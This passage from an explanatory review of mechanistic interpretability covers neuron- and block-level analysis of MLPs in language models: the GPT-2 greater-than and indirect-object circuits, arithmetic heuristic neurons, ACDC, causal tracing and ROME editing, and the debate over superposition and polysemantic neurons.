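(x + 10)·y/25 − y²/50 = −(y − x − 10)²/50 + (x + 10)²/50

The last term is the same for every end year, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The other terms give a bell curve that peaks ten years after the start year. If the two-digit years were the only possible tokens, these two neurons would put about 97% of the probability on valid years for any start year up to about 80. That is a probability difference of about 94%, higher than GPT-2 small's 81.7%.

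However, the cutoff sharpness would be only 0.9%, compared with GPT-2's 6.0%. A narrower curve could have a sharper cutoff, but only by concentrating the prediction on the first few years after the start. Unlike GPT-2, these two neurons can't spread probability over many valid years and still cut off abruptly at the start year.

The argument also covers only the direct route to the logits. If a neuron in MLP 10 had an activation equal to the start year, MLP 11 could in principle do the whole comparison with its own neurons. The table of direct contributions would then be a poor measure of the MLP 10 neuron's importance. This matters less for MLP 10 than for MLP 8, because most of MLP 10's effect is direct.

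### What remained unexplained

Even with both explanations, Hanna and colleagues could not say conclusively how the MLP blocks compute greater-than. The neuron tables show what each neuron adds for each start year, but not how its activation comes to depend on the start year.

Hanna and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the inputs of the MLP blocks. The start years lay in order along a curve, but ablating these directions changed performance very little. When they removed all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' outputs, the probability difference only fell from 81.7% to 64.7%.

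The circuit also works on some other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences like "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges. It recovered only 67.8% on increasing lists of years, but Hanna and colleagues raised that figure by adding MLP 7 and two more heads.

The circuit is also active on some other prompts where it should not be. In "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be below 32, but GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and predicts a later year. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model relies on other components and repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies between memorization and a general ability to compare numbers.

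### Later work on comparing numbers

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) re-examined MLP 10 using a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the block's output with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. They ranked features and neurons by how much their activations varied over 100 start years, kept the top ones and set the rest to zero. When they kept fewer than 24 units, features performed better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance much worse, apparently because it raised the logits of all years about equally.

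A learned feature also adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation, so the rank argument applies to it too. The most important features each respond to a range of start years and promote the years that follow. Dunefsky and colleagues recovered most of the performance with only a handful of features, but needed many more neurons to do the same. The neurons with the most variable activations don't necessarily have the largest effects, though, so choosing neurons better might have narrowed the gap. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, many transcoder features are really single neurons "in disguise".

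The computation does not depend on the particular blocks that Hanna and colleagues found. DistilGPT-2 is a compressed version of GPT-2 small with six layers, so it has no MLPs 8 to 11. According to *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), it retains 87.7% of the greater-than performance.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports single neurons that do track which of two numbers is larger. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with SwiGLU neurons, and prompts with endings such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second. Neurons in that layer's MLP block then compare the numbers within limited ranges, or detect that they fall within a particular range. Some neurons in layer 15 combine these results. Their activations are positive when the second number is larger and negative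 otherwise, across all two-digit numbers.

Attribution patching and further tests narrowed the 37,888 neurons in the two blocks down to 12, six in each. When Hindupur and colleagues patched the representation of the two numbers but held these 12 neurons at their old values, the patch was much less effective.

This is consistent with the rank argument, because the layer-15 neurons in Qwen have a simpler output to produce. In GPT-2's task, each start year requires a different pattern over about 100 end years. The Qwen neurons only have to represent whether the first or the second number is larger, which the sign of one activation can do. The model retrieves the number itself later. When Hindupur and colleagues patched activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, because the patch had transferred the position of the larger number rather than its value.

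They also had more success with the causal question that Hanna and colleagues left open. The numbers again lay along a curve, but patching a single direction at the first number's position produced the predicted answer in 94% of test cases. This result comes from a different model and task, so it does not show that GPT-2 small compares years in the same way.

### Arithmetic with many simple neurons

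*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) also moves from components to neurons, for arithmetic in larger models. Most of its results are for Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

Patching whole components gave a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks, with a faithfulness of 0.96. The heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. A linear classifier could read the answer there only from layer 16 onward, so Nikankin and colleagues looked for the calculation in the neurons of the last 16 MLP blocks. They found that 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness when they replaced all the others with their averages. That makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. About 45% of the neurons important for an operation were unique to it.

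Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One in layer 24 activates strongly for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are the same. Nikankin and colleagues call the combination a "bag of heuristics".

Each neuron again adds one fixed pattern, which promotes many wrong answers along with the right one. Suppose one neuron promotes the numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes those from 140 to 160, and a third promotes those ending in 8. The only number all three promote is 158, the answer to 226 − 68.

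An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. To test whether the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

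The researchers also studied problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong. These had more matching neurons than the problems it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. The researchers chose the rules by looking at activation patterns, so they may have missed rules that people don't easily recognize.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested whether the same neurons serve sums, word problems and Python code. When Llama 3 8B solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. However, the activations came from layers where the answer is already present,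 so the copying may simply have transferred it, which makes the result weaker evidence about how the model computes the answer. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons followed exactly the same types of rule in all three formats.

Counts of arithmetic neurons vary widely with the definition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the circuit for a single digit position contains on average 60.3% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B. It selected neurons by how well their activations distinguish digits. A neuron can carry information about a digit without being needed for the answer, so this count should be much higher than one based on ablation.

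Researchers also disagree about whether such neurons amount to an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes one camp that sees heuristics and another that sees an orderly procedure based on periodic patterns. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit parts of both accounts. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.2% of the layer's total, that are central to addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. These numbers are not comparable with the 200 neurons per layer above, because this experiment left every other layer intact.

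The activations of these neurons rise and fall as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For each period, the sum corresponds to a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock. The neurons with a period of 10, for example, together add a vector whose direction represents the last digit of the sum, so no single neuron has to identify the answer.

This arrangement also doesn't require a separate pattern for every answer. A position on a circle takes only two patterns, a sine and a cosine, and a period of 2 takes only one. The six periods therefore need 11 patterns, enough to identify any of 100 consecutive sums.

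The model uses the same neurons for questions such as "what month is six months after August?". It first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2 and indicate whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, some of the probability moved from the correct month to the months just before and after it.

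## What is gained and lost by treating an MLP block as one unit

Hanna and colleagues first tested whole blocks of GPT-2 small and found that MLP 10 mattered, so they knew which neurons to examine. Many circuit studies test whole blocks but never look inside the MLPs. Mueller and colleagues describe the main trade-off in choosing units as one between how fine the units are and how many there are, and they put whole layers and blocks at the coarse end.

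Treating an MLP block as one unit helps mainly because a model has few blocks, so researchers can patch every one exactly without first needing a theory of where the computation happens. The resulting graph is small enough for a person to read, and researchers can draw it without knowing what any neuron means.

The main loss is in explanation, because a test can show that a model's answer depends on a block but not how the block stores or uses the information. A block also has many roles, so intervening on it often disturbs behavior that the researcher wasn't studying. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat coarse units as starting points for finer-grained analysis, or as targets for applications such as model editing, where knowing the location may be enough.

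### When neurons inside a block cancel

Suppose a model should complete a sentence with "Mary" and not "John", and we measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In one MLP block, neuron A adds 3 to this difference, neuron B subtracts 3, and the other neurons add nothing. If we count only direct effects, zero ablation gives these results:

| Ablated unit | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
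| Whole block | 0 |
| Neuron A | −3 |
| Neuron B | +3 |

Treated as a single unit, the block appears to have no effect, so a researcher would leave it out of the circuit. That is harmless on this prompt, because the block doesn't change the difference. But if neuron B is inactive on other prompts, the block adds 3 to the difference there, and a circuit without it will be wrong.

Whether the block appears to have no effect also depends on the output measure. Neuron A might raise the logit of "Mary" by 3 while neuron B raises the logit of "John" by 3. The logit difference stays the same, but both names become more likely relative to every other word. A measure that compares the full probability distributions would detect this. If neuron B instead lowers the logit of "Mary" by 3, the two contributions cancel completely, and only testing the neurons separately can reveal them.

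### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "While Mary and John were working at the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the correct name (here, Mary) a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

They started at the logits and worked backward with path patching, using contrasting sentences with three unrelated names. They found 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main route has three steps:

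1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
2. Other heads carry this signal to the last token, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Those later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

In the circuit Wang and colleagues found, some heads act as backups when the name movers are ablated, and two "negative name movers" reduce the logit of the name they attend to. One of them, head 10.7, is in the same layer as head 10.0, an ordinary name mover, which increases that logit. If Wang and colleagues had treated each attention block as one node, the opposed effects of these two heads would have partly cancelled. Treating an MLP block as one node carries the same risk, and the block has thousands of neurons instead of 12 heads.

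Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when they mean-ablated all the other heads. They did not intervene on the 12 MLP blocks, which were all still running, so the 87% measures the 26 heads together with every MLP block. Their path patching also let one head influence another through the MLP blocks in between, so an arrow between two heads in their diagram can include MLP computation that the diagram doesn't show.

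Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP blocks in an appendix. Removing the first block reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the wrong name. Removing any one of the other 11 had little effect, but removing all 11 together lowered the difference from 3.56 to −1.1. These blocks may compensate for one another, or each may make a small contribution. Removing so much of the network could also do general damage that has little to do with names. Wang and colleagues left a closer study of the MLPs to future work.

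The circuit also failed a stricter test of completeness than the score defined earlier. Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model. The two behaved similarly when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets for which their logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

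Still, the circuit led to a correct prediction. Since the model relies on detecting a repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected that repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence would confuse it. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

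Treating each MLP block as one unit loses less of the explanation in this task than in greater-than. Much of this task is moving names between positions, which only attention heads can do, whereas in greater-than the MLP blocks compare the years.

### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the work of finding a circuit into three stages. Researchers choose a behavior and a way to measure it, then choose the units, and then patch repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates only the third stage.

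ACDC starts with the complete graph and moves backward from the output. At each node, it replaces the value carried by each incoming edge, one edge at a time, with the value from a contrasting prompt. It then uses KL divergence to measure how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's. If the replacement increases this distance by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

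On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand. ACDC's graph gives each attention head separate query, key and value inputs but each MLP block only one input, so about 96% of the edges end at a head. The search is therefore much finer for attention than for MLPs. It is practical only because the graph is coarse. A graph of single neurons would have far too many edges to test one by one.

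ACDC tends to miss units that work against the correct answer. Removing a negative name mover head increases the logit difference, so a search meant to keep this difference high will discard the head. With KL divergence, ACDC kept the negative heads only when the threshold was very small. No threshold can separate neurons with opposing effects within one MLP block, because ACDC treats the block as a single node.

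The results also depended heavily on the output measure. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges of the published greater-than circuit from all other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.85 with KL divergence but 0.46 with the probability difference that Hanna and colleagues used. These scores are only as reliable as the published circuits, which may contain unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

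After ACDC finds a circuit, researchers still have to work out what each node does. For the MLP blocks in the greater-than task, this was harder than finding the circuit.

### Locating facts in MLP blocks

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts, and tested this with a method called causal tracing.

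Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model runs normally and predicts "Seattle". In the second, random noise added to the subject's token vectors usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". The third run keeps the same noise, but the researcher restores part of the network to its value from the first run. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more important that part is. Causal tracing therefore tests whether restoring a part can bring the answer back, unlike ablation, which tests whether the model can do without it.

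Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced GPT-2 XL's probability for the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same position. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies them to the final position.

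The unit in these tests is often larger than a block. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing in practice restores several adjacent layers at once, ten in one example. Ten MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 neurons.

### Editing a block without reading its neurons

To test their claim, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which inserts a new fact by changing the write vectors in one MLP block. It treats the block as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is a vector of all of the block's activations at the subject's last token, averaged over several texts. The value is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. ROME optimizes this vector, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a".

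If k is the key, v is the desired value, and wᵢ is the write vector of neuron i, the new write vector is

wᵢ + uᵢ·Λ, where u = C⁻¹k and Λ = (v − current output) / (u·k)

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together on Wikipedia text. Every write vector moves along the same direction Λ, by an amount that depends on the neuron.

Suppose a block has two neurons and C is the identity matrix, so u = k. The activations for the subject are k = (2, 1) and the write vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the current output is (2, 1). To change it to (2, 6), ROME computes Λ = (0, 5)/5 = (0, 1). The new write vectors are (1, 2) and (0, 2), and the output is 2·(1, 2) + 1·(0, 2) = (2, 6).

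The edit also affects other subjects that use the same neurons. If another subject has activations (0, 1), its output changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2), a fifth of the intended change. The real C reduces this spillover by concentrating the change on combinations of activations that are rare in ordinary text.

The edit can be made without knowing what any neuron responds to. On 7,500 false statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one every time, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. On similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the model gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

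Knowledge Neurons, an alternative method that changes only selected neurons, made the model prefer the new answer in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. This result favors the block as a unit for editing, but Knowledge Neurons is only one neuron-level method, and it had been demonstrated on BERT, a different type of transformer.

### Tracing does not show where to edit

Meng and colleagues took the success of ROME as confirmation that facts are stored where causal tracing had found them. On average, edits did work best in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues tested whether this also holds for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gets right. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

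They found no such relationship. In layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

One possible reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and GPT-2 XL. They also changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, for example by making the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing then explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

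"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The paper doesn't dismiss causal tracing, which helped to show that the last token of the subject is important. But where a model carries a fact and where an edit can best change it are different questions. A successful edit to an MLP block is therefore weak evidence that the block stored the original fact, and even weaker evidence of how its neurons did so.

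Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats it on Gemma-2-2B and edits the MLP blocks in layers 3 to 10. It also compares edits in eight candidate ranges of layers on 1,000 facts, which is a more direct test of where editing works.

### Describing a block from the outside

An MLP block can be usefully described without examining its individual neurons. Path patching can show which components supply its input. Hanna and colleagues used it to find the attention heads that bring the start year to MLP 8. The logit lens can show which tokens the block's output promotes.

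A more complete description is a function that predicts the block's output from its input. For MLP 10 in the greater-than task, this could be a table of how much the block raises or lowers the model's score for each end year, given each start year. A researcher can test such a function by replacing the block's real output with the predicted one on new prompts and measuring how much of the behavior remains.

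If most of it remains, the description is good enough for someone who only wants to know what the block contributes to that behavior, and it may be enough for choosing which block to edit or examine next. But it gives no reason to expect the same function on other kinds of prompts, where different neurons may be active. It also doesn't show how to change one of the block's roles without affecting the rest.

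Splitting the block into neurons may not solve these problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. The paper calls it naive to use neurons, heads or layers as the parts, because networks do not naturally divide along these lines. When a description fails its test, the researcher may need a different description or different parts.

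### How recent circuit studies treat MLP blocks

Some recent studies still use whole MLP blocks. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats each one as a single node but usually splits every attention head into four nodes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, lets the researcher choose between giving each block one score and scoring every neuron separately. Scoring neurons separately takes more computation, but it matches the toolkit's functions for pruning and fine-tuning a model, which act on individual neurons.

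*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches for blocks, heads and neurons at the same time. Each unit has an adjustable mask that blends its normal activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt, and a single optimization sets all the masks. The "neurons" include both a block's activations and the entries of its output. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from output entries have to be far larger than circuits built from activations.

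*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares whole components with neurons on six tasks and five models. For each prompt, the researchers selected the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes selected for at least half of its prompts.

With integrated gradients, component circuits were much more consistent across prompts than neuron circuits, but they were hardly specific to their tasks. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the nodes selected for a single prompt when the nodes were components, and 3.9% when they were neurons. Ablating a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for neurons.

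The size of the circuits partly explains this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23 nodes. MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the task circuits in the two Gemma models, and each model has only 26 MLP blocks, so the circuits for different tasks were almost bound to overlap. With RelP, which found quite different circuits, the gap for components was larger but still only 5.4 points, compared with 26.8 for neurons.

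In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks. These blocks may do general work that every task needs, or different tasks may use different neurons within them. The researchers did not look inside the blocks to find out. They warn that edits to a block's weights, such as those made by ROME, could affect other behaviors that depend on the same weights.

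## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Splitting an MLP block into neurons helps only if we can tell what each neuron does, and many neurons seem to do several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and neurons that respond to only one thing are called monosemantic.

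If a polysemantic neuron is part of a circuit, its role there could involve any of the things it responds to. A researcher who ablates the neuron above to study how the model handles Korean may also impair the model's handling of citations.

For several years, the leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in Korean. With one neuron per feature, a block of 3,072 neurons could represent only 3,072 features. Under superposition, each feature has its own direction, a combination of activations across the neurons. A block can have far more directions than neurons, but those directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another.

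### Three features in two neurons

Suppose two gated neurons have to represent three features, each of which is either present or absent. A feature's direction lists the activations of the two neurons when only that feature is present. The three directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their directions add up. A later layer can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120°, or −0.5.

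If only feature 1 is present, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be 0, and the −0.5 that feature 1 adds to each is the interference. A ReLU removes it by setting both negative values to 0.

| Features present | Activations | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
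| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The ReLU no longer helps when features occur together. With two features present, each comes out at half its true strength. With all three, the directions cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present.

The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and leave out feature 3. The network then gets the first two exactly right, and the best it can do for the third is to guess its average value every time. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average squared errors are:

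Three features sharing two neurons: 3p²(1−p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

Two features with a neuron each: p(1−p)

| Probability of each feature | Error when sharing | Error when leaving one out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 33.3% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.563 | 0.250 |

Sharing is better when p is below one third, and much better when the features are rare. It causes errors only when at least two features occur at once, so its errors shrink with p², while the error from leaving a feature out shrinks only with p. If no two of the three features ever occurred together, sharing would cause no errors, however common each feature was.

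The benefit depends on the ReLU. Without it, the error from sharing would be 1.5p + 1.5p², which for every value of p is larger than the error from leaving out a feature.

Two neurons can hold even more features, such as five in directions spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighboring directions then have an interference of +0.31, which a ReLU leaves in place. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes the interference, and multiplying by 1.45 restores the feature that is present to 1. The subtraction also removes any feature with a strength below 0.31. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for this combination of large weights and negative offsets as a sign of superposition in real models.

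In 2022, Elhage and another group of colleagues trained small networks on compression problems of this kind in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The networks learned superposition when the features were rare enough. The most common and important features tended to get their own dimensions, while rarer ones shared dimensions. The experiments showed that training can produce superposition, but they did not show how much of it a language model contains, because the researchers had chosen the features and their frequencies themselves.

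### Several meanings in a neuron, several neurons for a feature

The example with three features creates two difficulties for anyone who studies single neurons. Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so it has several meanings. Features 2 and 3 each involve both neurons, so neither neuron represents them alone. Discussions of superposition often run the two difficulties together, although either can occur without the other:

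| Arrangement | Activations for feature A | Activations for feature B |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| A neuron with two meanings | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Features spread over neurons | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

When a neuron has two meanings, its activation doesn't show which feature is present, and ablating it affects both. A feature can also be spread over several neurons that each have one meaning. Each neuron is then easy to describe, but ablating one removes only part of the feature, so a circuit has to include them all. Features can be spread this way for reasons other than superposition, as in the greater-than computation in GPT-2 small.

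Neurons can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition because no feature can be a combination of neurons. Many of the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain the result with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The input contains one of four equally common features, A to D, and each has a different correct next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability.

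- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise guesses among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even if A and B have nothing in common. So finding polysemantic neurons does not by itself establish superposition. Gurnee and colleagues, like much of the field in 2023, defined polysemanticity as a consequence of superposition.

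### What turned researchers away from neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2020 article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues showed a circuit in the same network where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among neurons with other functions, so that later neurons could recover it. They found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the network's last layer.

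Gurnee and colleagues looked for similar patterns in language models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the activations in one layer, and limited each probe to at most k neurons. A neuron may represent a property alone if a probe works well using only that neuron, whereas a property that takes more neurons to predict is probably spread across them. The researchers tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

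In the early layers, many neurons responded to a large number of unrelated short phrases, and only a combination of neurons identified a particular phrase, such as "social security". Combinations are useful because they can far outnumber the neurons. For example, 20 neurons form 1,140 different groups of three. Weight statistics suggested that the first quarter of the MLP blocks uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

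In the middle layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to be dedicated to one broad property, such as whether the text is Python code. This was encouraging for anyone hoping to use neurons as the unit of explanation, but they wrote that their methods could not settle whether a neuron was truly monosemantic. A neuron that is active on nearly all French text and on a lot of other text may be polysemantic, or it may represent something broader than French.

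In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and the ratings were more discouraging. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, also in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

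The score of 0 provides little evidence about larger models. A block with 512 neurons has to help predict every kind of text, so training pushes it to use the same neuron for unrelated things much more strongly than it would push a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. At the time, though, the results from images, toy networks and language models all seemed to agree, and many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying the learned features that sparse autoencoders extract.

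### How the texts affect a neuron's apparent meaning

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect texts that activate it strongly and look for what the texts have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that the resulting explanations changed with the dataset. Shone and Dunlap cite this finding as one of the field's reasons for giving up on neurons.

Suppose a neuron responds to recipes and to chess openings. A researcher will call it a recipe neuron or a chess neuron depending on whether their text comes from cookbooks or chess columns. Even if the text includes both, a researcher who reads only some of it can miss one of the topics. If 5% of the neuron's strong activations come from chess, a random sample of 20 will contain no chess 36% of the time.

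Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar problem in choosing the texts a neuron should *not* respond to. To find a neuron for politicians, a researcher compares politicians' names with other text. If the other text is random words, a neuron for people in general will look like a politician neuron, because few random words are names. If it is the names of other people, a neuron for politics in general will also look like a politician neuron.

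### The argument that networks are "already clean"

The view that neurons are polysemantic was still standard in August 2026. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published that month by Turner, Wu and Batson, said that each neuron contributes to several features in a way that depends on the context. Two months later, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for this view, including evidence from Cammarata's own work.

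Cammarata now believes that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. If that is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes in pictures without cats or cars.

The circuit with cars and dogs has a different problem. In the worked example, superposition is useful only because a later layer can recover each feature from the combination of activations. Cammarata reports that no later neuron in InceptionV1 recovers the car feature from the dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

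Cammarata says the late layers were hard to interpret because flaws in the network's architecture overloaded them, and that weak interpretability tools made them look even less legible. Designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata applied such improvements without changing the network's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

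Cammarata then trained the network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, rather than combining more unrelated things as would be expected if superposition were at work. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

This experiment is the most persuasive evidence from images because it changes the number of neurons and tests a prediction of superposition. The result may not carry over to language. Kinds of car form a natural group, so a network with too few neurons can merge them without losing much. A language model also has to store many rare facts that may not belong to any useful broader category.

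Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret. They too had come to respond to sensibly related things.

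What researchers can learn from a neuron depends on why it responds to unrelated things. Under superposition, a network could combine its features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers learn very little from finding that two of them share a neuron. If neurons instead gain features by association, a shared neuron is a clue to how the network relates the two features.

### One main job for 90% of poles

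The essay's best-known number comes from Qwen3-32B, an open language model with SwiGLU neurons. From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that its poles (one for each sign of a neuron's activation) divide as follows:

| Share of poles | What they do |
|---|---|
| Roughly 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2 to 4% | Not yet understood |

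Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles raises the share of units with one job. A neuron whose poles have unrelated jobs would count as polysemantic in a tally of whole neurons, but here it counts as two poles with one job each. This is a reasonable choice for gated neurons, since their positive and negative activations tend to occur on different inputs.

Cammarata warns against taking the figure too literally, because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. Counting weak activations mostly adds related things like these, but it makes "one job" harder to define. The figure also depends on whether the researcher ranks activations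 by percentile or compares them with the neuron's strongest activation.

Faulty tools can bias the figure in the other direction by making a neuron's activations seem less related than they are. One tool assigned unrelated roles to the Titanic neuron because it analyzed only the text before each activation. This excluded the next word, which in many of those cases was "boat".

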